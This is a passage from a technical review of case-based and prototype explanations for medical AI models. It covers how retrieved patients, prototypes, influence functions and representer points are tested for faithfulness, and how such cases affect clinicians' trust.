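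On the chest X-rays, ProtoPNet's maps placed almost all the pneumonia prototypes in the background of the image. ProtoPFaith's maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also general anatomy such as the heart and spine. They often covered much of the image, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that they are harder to interpret. A small box is easier to read, but it may make the network's comparison look more local than it was.

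Examining the prototypes revealed one serious fault, in a network trained to detect pneumonia. The network had room for 14 prototypes but learned only three different ones, two for one class and one for the other. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on healthy and sick patients, was still 79.8 percent, so the score alone would not have shown the problem.

### Whether people see the same similarity

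In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) tested whether recordings that a network matches also look alike to people. Seven final-year medical students trained to read ECGs reviewed prototypes from two networks for 20 recordings covering four diagnoses. They judged whether each prototype was a good example of the diagnosis and whether it convincingly matched the query recording.

One network learned its prototypes from the diagnoses in PTB-XL, much as ProtoECGNet does. The other, ProtoSSL, first learned 1,000 prototypes from a different collection of ECGs without seeing any diagnoses. It was trained to match two recordings from the same patient to the same prototypes. ProtoSSL then assigned each diagnosis the prototypes that best separated patients who had it from those who didn't, and linked them to real PTB-XL recordings.

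| | ProtoSSL | Prototypes learned from diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Good example of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Convincing match | 82.9% | 67.9% |
| Average AUROC on PTB-XL | 0.881 | 0.900 |

The more accurate network had the less convincing prototypes. Song and colleagues suggest that training on diagnoses selects patterns that help separate the classes, even if people don't regard them as typical. The group was small, but all seven students must have rated ProtoSSL higher on both questions, because the reported p-value of 0.0156 is the lowest this statistical test can give with seven people.

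The students found about a third of the second network's matches unconvincing, even though the study included only recordings that both networks had diagnosed correctly. The study therefore cannot show whether an unconvincing match would alert a doctor to a wrong diagnosis, or whether a convincing one would make the error harder to notice.

*PIP-Net*, an image network from 2023, also uses training without labels to make its prototypes more meaningful to people, but it learns them for only one task. *ProtoPool* needs fewer prototypes because several classes can share them, but Song and colleagues cite a user study that found this sharing made the explanations significantly harder to interpret than ProtoPNet's. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) leaves ProtoPNet unchanged and adds a method for explaining the prototypes after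 training.

Keeping the set of prototypes small enough to examine can also reduce accuracy. With 14 prototypes per diagnosis, ProtoSSL did worse on four of six ECG collections than the same encoder trained without a prototype layer. On a collection covering 12 labels for structural heart disease, it caught up when it had at least 8,000 training recordings and 83 prototypes per label, which would give a doctor 996 prototypes to review.

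## Testing whether the retrieved patients reflect the network's computation

NN-kNN and prototype networks compute their predictions from cases, so a full list of those cases and their weights correctly records the final step of the computation. In a twin system, a separate program finds the patients after the network has made its prediction. Those patients may not reflect the network's computation, so developers have to test whether they do.

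### The objection to showing neighbours

Dodge (2022) argues in *Position* that case-based explanations of this kind are misleading. Telling a defendant that the records contain ten identical people, six of whom reoffended, implies that the system decides by counting similar people. k-NN does decide this way, but most networks multiply and add a person's data using numbers learned in training, and they no longer use the records once training ends. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, the explanation is unsound. Dodge says anyone who presents neighbours as the reason for such a network's decision is "lying to people", and advises against case-based explanation unless the predictor is k-NN or something like it.

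The mismatch is visible in what Dodge calls a self-refuting explanation. For example, a system might label a patient high-risk but report that only 10 percent of similar patients had the outcome. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) measured how often this happened with a model that predicted reoffending from five facts, such as age group and number of previous convictions. Each fact had only a few possible values, so many defendants had exact matches in the training data. In 16 percent of test cases, fewer than half of these matches had the outcome the model predicted. In 24 percent, the share was between 45 and 55 percent, which the researchers considered too even to justify the prediction. The two groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added.

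The model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, so these figures don't show how often neighbours' outcomes would differ from a neural network's prediction. A better distance measure would not remove the problem, though, because people with identical features still have different outcomes in these data. Such people are at distance zero however the features are weighted, and the model gives them all the same prediction.

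A contradiction doesn't necessarily mean the prediction is wrong. The model learns from everyone in the training data, so its prediction can reasonably differ from the outcome of most of the three or four exact matches. A clinician would still want to know that the closest patients did not have the predicted outcome. A screen could make this less confusing by listing each retrieved patient's actual outcome alongside the network's prediction for that patient. Poché and colleagues point out that retrieval methods don't always check whether the current patient and the retrieved patient receive the same prediction.

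### What a twin system can claim

One reply to Dodge is that a twin system only needs to claim similarity. The screen can show past patients whom the network represents much as it represents the new one, along with their outcomes, without making any claim about what caused the prediction. Keane and Kenny therefore class these cases as post-hoc explanations, meaning evidence supplied after the network has produced its answer.

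A clinician cannot conclude from this claim alone that the network looked up these patients, or that its prediction would have been different without them. The share of neighbours who needed intensive care is also not the network's estimate of the risk.

People may draw such conclusions anyway. In the reoffending study, some participants who saw matching cases discussed whether it was fair to decide by comparing a defendant with similar people, although the model made no such comparison. A label such as "similar patients" may not prevent this misunderstanding.

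Dodge also doubts that similar cases justify a decision, and cites the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks because "that's where the money is." This is a fact about banks, but it doesn't show that robbing them was a good idea. Dodge thinks similar cases provide context in the same way. The comparison seems too strong for medicine, where the outcomes of comparable patients are ordinary evidence about a prognosis.

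Retrieved patients that are good evidence about the prognosis may still not be enough to explain the network's prediction. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, which discusses biomedical decisions, argues that explanations in this field need to be faithful, and treats plausibility as important but not indispensable. Even a modest claim about the network, such as that it represents two patients similarly, can be false.

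### Agreement between the neighbours and the network

The easiest test is to measure how often the network's predictions match those of k-NN using the retriever's distance. Low agreement is strong evidence against the retriever, because the retrieved patients would often suggest a different outcome from the one the network predicted. The retriever gains much less support from high agreement.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, give an example of the weakness. They trained a network to bid a low, medium or high price when selling electricity, based on the current demand, the demand an hour earlier and the time. They compared it with an explicit case-based rule, which finds the 50 most similar past situations and adds up what each bid would have earned in them, giving more weight to more similar situations. The network and the rule chose the same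 bid for 95.9 percent of inputs. But for the most aggressive bid, the correlation between the network's scores and the rule's was only 0.112, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is none.

A neural network and a case-based system could agree on which patients should go to intensive care but rank the remaining patients quite differently. A doctor who used the case-based system to understand the network would then predict the network's decisions correctly but misunderstand the reasons for them.

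Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, proposed two simple checks on the most similar case. One, the *identical class test*, requires this case to belong to the class the network predicted. They worried that people who are told a picture shows a cat because it resembles a picture of a dog may start to ignore even accurate predictions.

In the *identical subclass test*, researchers randomly merge the original classes into two larger ones and train a network to distinguish only those two. They then check whether the case retrieved as most similar to a test case comes from the same original class. In a medical version, the network would be trained to predict intensive care, and for a patient with sepsis the method should retrieve another patient with sepsis rather than someone with a heart attack.

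Hanawa and colleagues describe both checks as minimal tests of plausibility. A faithful retriever could fail the subclass test if the network treated the two illnesses alike, so they first confirmed that their networks distinguished the subclasses. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) reuses both checks and notes that with C equally common classes, a random retriever would pass 1 time in C.

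### Randomising the network

Researchers can test whether retrieval depends on what a network learned by replacing its learned weights with random ones. Hanawa and colleagues adapted this test from earlier research on heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's prediction. They rank all the training cases by similarity to a query, first with the trained network and then with the random one. If the two rankings are nearly the same, retrieval depends little on what the network learned.

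The invented network ranks the patients A, B, C using its hidden representations. If a random network ranked them B, C, A, the correlation between the rankings would be −0.5. A retriever that compared patients only on age and respiratory rate would rank them B, C, A for both networks, so the correlation would be 1. The Okayama diagnostic system would also fail the test, because it ranks published cases by their symptoms alone.

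Hanawa and colleagues ran the three tests on image, text and table data. These are their results for straight-line distance.

| What the distance compares | Randomisation test | Same class as predicted | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded inputs | failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Last hidden layer | passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| All hidden layers together | failed | 84.8% | 69.1% |

The distance over all hidden layers failed the test because its two rankings had a correlation above 0.7 on two of the datasets, possibly because early layers retain much of the original input even when their weights are random. The last hidden layer passed. It was much better than the recorded inputs at finding cases of the predicted class, but no better at finding the right subclass. A doctor shown neighbours from that layer may therefore see patients with the predicted outcome but a different illness.

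Passing the test shows that the network affects the ranking, but not that the ranking describes the network correctly. For example, a program that shuffled the patients using the network's weights as the random seed would also pass.

People also cannot rely on how reasonable the retrieved cases look. On artificial data, Yan and colleagues used an untrained network to select 30 cases for each input, then took a weighted vote of those cases on which of three options was best. The vote was right 88.5 percent of the time, compared with 94.5 percent with the trained network. So even cases selected without any training on the task would have looked convincing for most inputs.

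### Removing cases and retraining

The direct way to test whether the retrieved patients affected a prediction is to remove them from the training data, retrain the network and see whether the prediction changes. A twin system requires retraining because the patients it retrieves can affect its network only through training. PRISM passes retrieved patients to a language model, so researchers could replace those patients without retraining.

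Retraining for every patient is usually too expensive, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this older statistical technique to neural networks. It uses the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. If a program removes stored patient z from n training patients, the loss for query patient q changes by approximately

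(1/n) × g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here g_z is the *gradient* for patient z, a list showing how z's loss would change if each of the network's internal numbers increased slightly. Training on z moves those numbers in the opposite direction. g_q is the same list for the query patient. H is a matrix describing how steeply the average loss over the whole training set rises when the internal numbers change. A positive result means that removing z would make the prediction worse. Since a new patient's outcome is unknown, a program explaining a prediction uses the predicted outcome to compute g_q.

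The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible average loss and that the loss is bowl-shaped, which is rarely true of neural networks. Koh and Liang therefore compared the estimates with the results of retraining. On handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the retraining results for logistic regression. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 cases with the largest estimated influence.

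That result may not carry over to much larger models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for large language models corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of changing the training data.

Koh and Liang give an example of how useful influence can be in medicine. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. They deliberately created a fault by removing 20 children who had not returned from the training data, which left only four children under ten, three of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many of the children in the test data. For one of these mistakes, the four remaining children each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. Inspecting the model's weights had not revealed the problem, because 14 of the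 127 features had a larger weight than the feature for being a child.

However, the most influential patients may not resemble the query patient. In another of Koh and Liang's experiments, some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish were photographs of dogs. Hanawa and colleagues found that influence functions passed the randomisation test, but the top-ranked case belonged to the predicted class only 37.2 percent of the time. A few unusual cases had such large gradients that the formula ranked them at the top for many queries. Such cases can help a developer find errors in the data, but a clinician would struggle to see why they were retrieved.

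Hanawa and colleagues recommend comparing only the directions of the gradients. This raised the figure to 99.6 percent. Some of that success comes from how the measure works. Each gradient depends on the case's class, and the query's gradient uses the class the network predicted, so cases with that class start with an advantage.

Even actual retraining can give an unclear answer. If the case base contains fifty patients very like A, removing A may barely change the network's predictions, even though the network learned a lot from the group. Developers can avoid this problem by removing all the retrieved patients together and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen patients.

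Training also involves chance, for example in the order in which the network receives the patients. Two networks trained on the same records can therefore give different predictions, so a difference after removing patients may be due to chance rather than their absence. *MAGIC* (2025) addresses this by estimating how a particular trained model would have turned out if only its training data had been different.

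### Dividing a score among past patients

Instead of removing patients, a program can try to write the network's score as a sum with one term for each past patient. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, showed that this is possible for the last layer if training includes a penalty, of strength λ, on the size of that layer's weights. When training has settled, the push from the prediction errors exactly balances the penalty:

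(1/n) × Σ e_i f_i + 2λw = 0

In this equation, f_i is the last hidden representation of patient i, and w is the list of weights in the last layer. For a yes-or-no outcome with the usual loss, e_i is the predicted probability minus the actual outcome, which is 1 or 0. Solving for w and multiplying by the query patient's hidden representation, f_q, gives

score(q) = Σ [−e_i ÷ (2λn)] × (f_i · f_q)

The product f_i · f_q is large when the two representations are long and point in similar directions. The patients with the largest terms in this sum are the *representer points*. Positive terms raise the score and negative terms lower it.

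Suppose a network gives patient C a 40 percent risk of needing intensive care. C did need it, so the error is −0.6 and C raises the score of patients with similar representations. Another patient who needed intensive care had a predicted risk of 99 percent, so that patient's error is −0.01 and they contribute almost nothing. Representer points therefore tend to be patients whose outcomes the network predicted poorly, whereas a doctor would probably expect typical patients.

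If a network was trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues refit its last layer with the penalty to reproduce the original outputs. For one image network, this took less than a minute, and the sum matched the network's outputs almost perfectly.

The method of Yan and colleagues uses past patients' outcomes instead of the network's errors. They keep the trained network's hidden representation, φ(x), and fit a new linear model to it:

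Q(x) = vᵀφ(x)

The weights v are those that minimise the squared differences between the model's estimates and the recorded outcomes, r_i. At the minimum,

G v = Σ φ(x_i) r_i, where G = Σ φ(x_i) φ(x_i)ᵀ

G is a matrix that records how the hidden numbers vary together across all the stored patients. If G has an inverse, then v = G⁻¹ Σ φ(x_i) r_i. Substituting this into the linear model gives

Q(x) = Σ α_i(x) r_i, where α_i(x) = φ(x_i)ᵀ G⁻¹ φ(x)

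Each patient's outcome now has its own coefficient, α_i(x), which depends only on the hidden representations. G has no inverse if, for example, there are fewer patients than numbers in each hidden representation. In their experiments, Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a very small penalty to the fit.

For the invented patients, the calculation gives a fitted stay of 5.7 days.

| Invented patient | Hidden representation | Coefficient | Hospital stay | Contribution |
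|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.2) | 1.35 | 6 days | 8.10 days |
| B | (0.6, 0.5) | −0.05 | 11 days | −0.53 days |
| C | (0.2, 0.2) | −0.23 | 8 days | −1.84 days |

The query patient's representation can also be built from the other three using the coefficients. Taking 1.35 times A's representation and subtracting 0.05 times B's and 0.23 times C's gives (0.6, 0.2). Subtraction is necessary because the query patient's second number is a third of the first, a lower ratio than for A, B or C, and adding positive multiples of their representations can't produce a ratio that low.

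The sum is exact for the fitted model but not for the network. The fitted model uses the network's hidden layers but replaces the output layer with weights calculated from the recorded stays. The network might predict 7 days for the same patient, and the table would not explain the difference.

### Why negative coefficients are not degrees of relevance

Yan and colleagues asked whether the coefficients could be interpreted as measures of relevance, as in *case-based decision theory*, an economic theory of how people choose by remembering past situations. In that theory, the value of an option is the sum of its past results, each multiplied by the relevance of the case. Relevance can be zero but not negative, so the coefficients can be interpreted this way only if none of them is negative.

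The invented patients fail this condition. An irrelevant patient would have a coefficient of zero, but C's is −0.23. If C had stayed 18 days instead of 8, the fitted stay for the query patient would fall by 2.3 days, to 3.4. It would make no sense to tell a clinician that C is somewhat relevant and that C's long stay is a reason to expect a short one for the query patient. The coefficients' magnitudes don't work as a ranking either, because C's is larger than B's even though B is closer to the query patient. Replacing the negative coefficients with zero doesn't help, because the fitted stay then rises to 8.1 days.

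The contributions also don't show what would happen if a patient were missing. B contributes −0.53 days, so deleting that term would raise the estimate to 6.3 days. But removing B and fitting the model again lowers the estimate to 5.3 days, because the coefficients of A and C change.

### When the fitted model and the network decide alike

For a choice between options, the fitted model scores each option. Yan and colleagues prove that the fitted model and the network must choose the same option if the fitted model's top option leads the runner-up by more than twice the largest difference between the fitted model's and the network's scores for any option. In the worst case, the network scores the top option lower by that difference and the runner-up higher by the same amount, which reduces the lead by twice the difference.

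In one electricity example, the network scored the three bids at 13.9, 7.4 and −2.4, and the fitted model scored them at 14.1, 6.1 and −2.6. The fitted model's top bid led by 8.0. This is more than twice the largest difference between the two models' scores, which was 1.3, so the condition holds.

| Task | Same decision, all inputs | Inputs that meet the condition | Same decision, other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
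| Electricity bids | 99.2% | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| Approval levels, census data | 98.3% | 91.9% | 79.1% |
| Credit limits | 95.3% | 79.9% | 78.7% |

The condition has limited use for a single patient, because checking it requires the network's score for every option, and anyone who has those scores can see directly whether the two models select the same one. Even when they do, some coefficients may be negative, and the network may not have weighted the cases as the fitted model does.

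### How well the decomposition performed

Yan and colleagues tested the contributions on artificial data in which a case-based rule determined the results. The contributions correlated at 0.60 with reference values, compared with −0.02 for influence functions and 0.03 for a representer-point method.

This comparison favours the researchers' decomposition. The reference value for each training case was its similarity to the query multiplied by the difference in results between the two best options, and the decomposition also multiplies a coefficient by that difference. Influence functions instead estimate the effect of removing a case, which depends on how badly the model fits it. The researchers also calculated the influence scores for the fitted linear model rather than the network.

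Removing the ten cases that most supported a decision and refitting the model barely changed the winning class's lead. The effect was not clearly different from that of removing ten cases at random. The decomposition therefore describes how one fitted model adds up its score, but it gives little indication of which cases the decision depends on.

In the electricity task, all 250 inputs checked had some negative coefficients, and about 44 percent of all coefficients were negative. The condition also failed for every test input in the artificial task, even though a case-based rule had produced the data. A network can therefore learn to reproduce case-based decisions even if its hidden representation doesn't yield usable degrees of relevance.

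A short list of cases can also mislead. For the electricity decision with the lead of 8.0, Yan and colleagues print three supporting and three opposing cases. Together these six contribute −0.7 to the lead, favouring the runner-up, while the rest of the more than 13,000 training cases contribute 8.7.

The cases with the largest coefficients were also less stable than the decisions. After 500 of 2,000 rounds of training on the artificial data, the fitted model already chose the same option as the network for 93.5 percent of inputs, but only about 21 of the top 30 cases were still in the top 30 at the end. If a hospital trained its network for longer, a doctor could see different patients beside the same prediction.

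Applying the method to treatment decisions would raise another problem, because the calculation requires the outcome of every option for every stored case. Yan and colleagues had these outcomes because they defined them with formulas, but a hospital has only the outcome of the treatment each patient received. For a single recorded outcome, such as length of stay, the calculation can use the hospital's data directly.

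### Tests on clinical models

None of these decision tasks was medical, and recent clinical research on faithfulness has largely tested heat maps instead of retrieved patients. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 medical-imaging studies, found few standard ways to evaluate explanations. It recommends hiding the highlighted parts of an image and measuring how much the prediction changes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which examines heat maps for a network that classifies breast MRI scans, warns that a map can overlap a tumour because of the image's structure or preparation, even if the network relied on something else. Similarly, a retrieved patient can share the query patient's diagnosis only because the diagnosis is common.

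Heat maps are easier to test than retrieved patients because the highlighted region is part of the network's input. A researcher can hide that region and rerun the same network in seconds, but testing a retrieved training patient properly requires retraining the network.

*Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging, recommends measuring faithfulness and plausibility separately. It gives the example of a faulty model that uses patient information in the background of the image to distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. An explanation that highlighted the background would look wrong to a doctor but would describe the model correctly. Similarly, a retriever that returned patients from the same hospital because the network had learned to recognise the scanner would be faithful but implausible, so a test of plausibility alone would reject it.

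*Attributing Cohen's d* (2026) comes closer to a removal test for past patients. It studies models that estimate people's age from biological measurements. If a model estimates that someone is older than they are, the gap may be a sign of disease. The study measured how much this gap differed between people with a disease and healthy people, in units of the spread within the groups. It then removed the people from the training data who, by its estimates, most affected the average gap. In one comparison, the difference between the groups rose from 0.36 to 1.11 as the study removed more of these people, but stayed at 0.36 when it removed people at random.

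This is good evidence that the method identified people in the training data who influenced the models. However, the test measured how removing many people changed a group's average, so it doesn't show whether removing a few similar patients would change the prediction for one person.

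## Choosing which patients to show and how to show them

A retriever can rank every patient in the case base, but a clinician has time to look at only a few. A developer can show the nearest patients, a similar patient who seemed less likely than the current patient to have the predicted outcome but had it anyway, a similar patient with a different outcome, or a count of the outcomes of all the close matches.

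Suppose the hypothetical network predicts that the query patient will need intensive care, the retriever compares recorded findings, and risk rises with age and respiratory rate. Each past patient then has a different use.

| What the screen shows | Invented patient | Compared with the query patient | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest case | B | same age, breathing slightly more slowly | yes |
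| A fortiori case | C | younger, same respiratory rate | yes |
| Nearest unlike neighbour | A | much younger, same respiratory rate | no |
| Summary of outcomes | A, B and C | | 2 of 3 |

### The nearest case

A clinician can compare a patient's record with the nearest case finding by finding and check whether anything important differs. For example, *CogCBR*, the gait-screening system, correctly identified one person with Parkinson's disease whose seven nearest cases all had the disease. The person walked at only 0.68 metres per second and spent 38.4 percent of the time with both feet on the ground. Both are established signs of Parkinson's disease, so a clinician could check the match against medical knowledge.

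A close match can still be weak evidence, because closeness measures how much two patients differ but not which of them is sicker. If B had been older and breathing faster than the query patient, B's need for intensive care would be little reason to expect the healthier query patient to need it too.

### A fortiori cases

An *a fortiori* ("with stronger reason") case is a past patient who had the predicted outcome despite being at lower risk than the query patient, so choosing one requires considering the direction of the differences between them. C was younger than the query patient and breathing at the same rate but still needed intensive care, so there is even more reason to expect that the query patient will need it. B supports the same argument more weakly because B breathed only slightly more slowly than the query patient.

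Such a case lies between the query patient and the *decision boundary*, where the prediction changes. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, showed how to find one without asking experts which values of each finding are worse. In one version, the program first finds the nearest patient with a different outcome, which here is A. It then considers patients who had the predicted outcome and are closer to the query patient than A is. B and C both qualify, and the program picks C because C is more similar to A.

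In an earlier experiment that Cummins and Bridge cite, an expert preferred a case of this kind to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query. But a suitable case doesn't always exist. On records of drinkers in Dublin pubs, the three versions of KLEOR found none for 20 to 41 percent of queries and returned the nearest case with the predicted outcome instead. A clinician would need to know when this happens, because the "stronger reason" may no longer apply.

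*Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool* (Walsh, Doyle and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that advises whether to admit children with bronchiolitis, a viral chest infection. In a sample printout, the system recommends admission and shows an earlier child who was older and responded better to treatment than the current patient, but whom doctors still admitted.

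The printout then lists findings that weaken the argument. Before treatment, the current patient had slightly more oxygen in the blood and no retractions (skin drawing in around the ribs during breathing), whereas the earlier child had moderate retractions. The earlier child was healthier in some respects and sicker in others. A doctor who saw only the findings that support the argument might accept it too easily. The generated text also needs checking. It mentions the current patient's lower heart rate after treatment, but the accompanying table gives 129 for both children.

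Clinicians disagreed about how useful these cases were. Walsh and colleagues collected ratings for 109 children from the emergency clinicians who had treated them and from two specialists. The specialists agreed no more than expected by chance on whether the past case was useful (kappa of −0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they agreed moderately on the recommendation itself (kappa of 0.56). A developer who designs a display around one expert's preferences may find that other doctors don't share them.

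A fortiori cases are also more likely to be wrongly recorded, because the program searches at the edge of a group, where Cummins and Bridge point out that such errors tend to lie. Showing a single convincing case can also hide the fact that the neighbours were almost evenly split. Cummins and Bridge asked 30 staff and students which of two cases better convinced them of a prediction, but they used only correct predictions, so their results cannot show whether these cases would be just as convincing when the prediction was wrong.

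The program could run the same search on a neural network's hidden representations, but it isn't obvious whether a higher or lower number in them means a healthier patient. A clinician could follow the argument only if the recorded findings also showed that the past patient was at lower risk.

### The nearest unlike neighbour

The *nearest unlike neighbour* is the most similar case whose outcome differs from the one predicted. In the bronchiolitis system, it might be a child whom doctors sent home. The clinician can look for how the two patients differ and judge whether that justifies a different decision. Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham argue in *Gaining Insight through Case-Based Explanation* (2004) that people can learn from such pairs because, if the data are not noisy, the findings that don't match account for the difference in outcome.

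That condition is hard to check for a single pair. A differs from the query patient only in age, so a clinician might conclude that A avoided intensive care because A was younger. If A's family had agreed on comfort care, as in the earlier example, that conclusion would be wrong.

The nearest unlike neighbour may also be nothing like the query patient, because the program always returns one if anyone in the case base had a different outcome. In the neonatal case base described earlier, a healthy baby's nearest unlike neighbour would be one of the few babies who died, however poor the match. Showing that case could cause needless alarm.

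Showing the distance helps, but Dodge points out that the same distance can matter more near the decision boundary. A small change in a patient's findings may change the prediction there, but it makes no difference far from the boundary.

### A summary of outcomes

A program can report how many of the close cases had each outcome instead of selecting individuals, so a clinician can check whether the patient on the screen is typical. Seven neighbours who all have Parkinson's disease are better evidence than one, and a mixed group suggests that the prediction may be uncertain. If most neighbours had a different outcome, the summary is one of Dodge's self-refuting explanations.

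The result depends on which patients the program counts. It can count all patients within a fixed distance, or only a fixed number of the nearest ones. Dodge also describes a search that continues until it has found a certain number of patients with a particular outcome. That method can't be used to estimate how common the outcome is, because it selects patients for having that outcome.

Small groups give imprecise percentages. If 7 of 10 similar patients recovered, a 95 percent confidence interval for the recovery rate runs from about 35 to 93 percent. If 70 of 100 recovered, the interval narrows to about 60 to 79 percent, but a group that large will include less similar patients. One participant in the reoffending study noticed the problem of small groups, objecting that the system had compared the defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom barely half had reoffended.

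Another limitation is that the neighbours' diagnoses may not reveal when a prediction is wrong. *CogCBR* reports that, on average, 75 percent of the neighbours shared the person's true diagnosis when the prediction was right, but only 34 percent did when it was wrong. A clinician doesn't know the true diagnosis, though, and can count only the neighbours that match the prediction. With two possible diagnoses, an average of 75 percent match a right prediction and 66 percent match a wrong one. That is about 5.3 and 4.6 of the seven neighbours, a difference too small to identify errors reliably.

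### How counterexamples affected trust

In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson of Indiana University compared four ways of presenting cases. They recruited 110 people, of whom 89 completed the study correctly. The participants were mostly young and well educated, and 90 percent had a background in science or technology. Each read 12 descriptions of a person's visit to a bar, and for each one a case-based program predicted whether the person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving.

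With each prediction, participants saw one of four formats: the nearest case alone, the nearest case with a table of similarities and differences, the nearest case with the same comparison written as text, or the nearest case with the nearest unlike neighbour. Each participant saw every format three times. They rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the system's decision-making, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions.

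Adding the nearest unlike neighbour lowered all three ratings by about 0.25 to 0.3 points compared with showing the nearest case alone, after adjusting for similarity and for whether the prediction was correct. Gates and colleagues had expected it to help people judge how far the nearest case applied. Ratings with the comparison table and text did not differ significantly from those with the nearest case alone. Letting participants see more of the search, by having the program ask questions one at a time, made no significant difference either.

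About half of the predictions in this study were wrong, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. Participants were never told this, and their average trust was above the midpoint of the scale for every format. Since they had good reason to distrust the program, the format with the lowest trust rating misled them least, judged by these ratings. Lower trust would be a fault if the predictions were usually right.

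If the counterexample lowered trust more when the prediction was wrong, it would help people catch errors, but an equal drop for right and wrong predictions would only make them more sceptical. Gates and colleagues did not report whether the drop differed. They do describe an earlier study by Doyle's group, covering bronchiolitis and two other subjects, in which counterexamples had little effect overall but were useful when people thought a recommendation was incorrect. They also suggest that experts in a harder field might make better use of counterexamples.

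Until someone tests this with clinicians, a sensible rule would be to show the nearest unlike neighbour whenever it is about as close to the patient as the nearest case with the predicted outcome. In that situation, similar patients had different outcomes, and leaving out the counterexample would gain trust by hiding evidence against the prediction.

### Showing why two patients count as similar

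A clinician also needs to see what makes a retrieved patient similar. A full record may contain too much to compare. Cummins and Bridge saw an expert struggle with cases that had 14 attributes, but they warn that leaving some attributes out could make users suspect the system of hiding something.

Lamy and colleagues designed a two-part display for breast cancer. One part is a scatter plot that preserves each past patient's distance from the query patient. The distances between past patients are less reliable, because a two-dimensional plot can't preserve every distance among patients who differ in many ways. Two past patients who appear close together may therefore be quite different.

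The other part uses coloured boxes to show which characteristics patients share. Classifying patients by these shared characteristics was about as accurate as k-NN on three public datasets. Medical experts found the display interesting because it showed why the cases were similar. Gates and colleagues report a very positive response in its user study, which had only 11 participants. The first version helped doctors choose among four broad kinds of treatment, such as surgery or chemotherapy. *Hierarchical visual case-based reasoning for supporting breast cancer therapy* extends it to choosing the exact treatment, such as a particular operation.

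*CogCBR* uses a list instead. For each of the closest patients, it shows the diagnosis, the distance and the three gait features that its developers describe as contributing most to the similarity, and whether each feature is higher or lower. But the program selects the features with the largest weighted difference, w × |q − c|, where q and c are the two patients' values, so the list shows where the patients differ most after weighting. If two patients walked at exactly the same speed, the weighted difference for speed would be zero and speed would rank last. The list is useful for checking how a past patient differs, but a second list is needed to show important features on which the two patients match.

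The developers also propose showing each neighbour's age, sex and recording conditions, which are not used to calculate the distance. This lets a clinician notice, for example, that all the neighbours are much older than the query patient.

With images, a system can mark matching regions instead of naming features. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) adds this to a twin system. The program first finds the position in the query image's feature map that contributed most to the predicted class. It then searches the feature maps of the 50 nearest training images for the position with the most similar list of numbers, skipping positions that mattered little to the network's classification of the training image. Finally, it draws a box around each of the two matching regions.

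To check that such regions matter, Kenny and colleagues hid them in the training images and trained the network further. With a version of the method that divides images into irregular patches, accuracy on bird photographs fell to 45.9 percent, compared with 61.6 percent after hiding random patches. On a larger and more varied collection, the two accuracies were closer, at 65.7 and 68.4 percent. The boxes in the main version also depend on positions in the feature map, so they have the weakness that Wolf and colleagues found in ProtoPNet.

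In a test with 163 people, the boxes changed how correct some wrong classifications seemed. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how correct the network's labels were for everyday photographs, most of them misclassified. Each photograph came with a similar training image, with or without boxes. Most errors were obvious, but some were ambiguous, such as a pie decorated with lemons that the network had labelled "lemon". In one of the two sets of photographs, boxes raised the average rating of ambiguous errors from 2.83 to 3.04.

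Kenny and colleagues regard this as better calibration, since the label "lemon" is partly right. The evidence is weak, because they separated out the ambiguous images after seeing the ratings and used a one-sided test (p = 0.036). If the effect is real, it is more worrying in medicine, where a shadow on an X-ray may reasonably suggest two diseases when the patient has only one. A box around a matching shadow could make the wrong diagnosis look more plausible.

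### What to report alongside the cases

The display should state how many cases the program retrieved and how many it shows. If seven patients contributed to a prediction and the screen has room for three, the clinician still needs the outcomes of all seven.

A clinician can't tell from a raw distance alone whether a match is good. For example, *CogCBR* reported a nearest distance of 0.97 for the Parkinson's patient described above and 0.53 for a healthy person, and classified both correctly. A program can put a distance in context by comparing it with the distance from each stored patient to their own nearest neighbour. In the invented case base, these distances are 0.20, 0.22 and 0.20, so the query patient's match at 0.1 is unusually close. In a real case base, the screen could show that a match is closer than, say, 80 percent of such pairs.

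Developers can use the same comparison to set a limit beyond which the program reports that no similar patient exists. If 95 percent of stored patients have their nearest match within the limit, about 1 in 20 new patients from a similar population will get this message. A stricter limit gives fewer poor matches but leaves more patients without an explanation. The right balance depends on how much harm a poor match could do.

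A confidence score doesn't replace this check. *CogCBR* calculates confidence from p, its estimated probability of disease:

confidence = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

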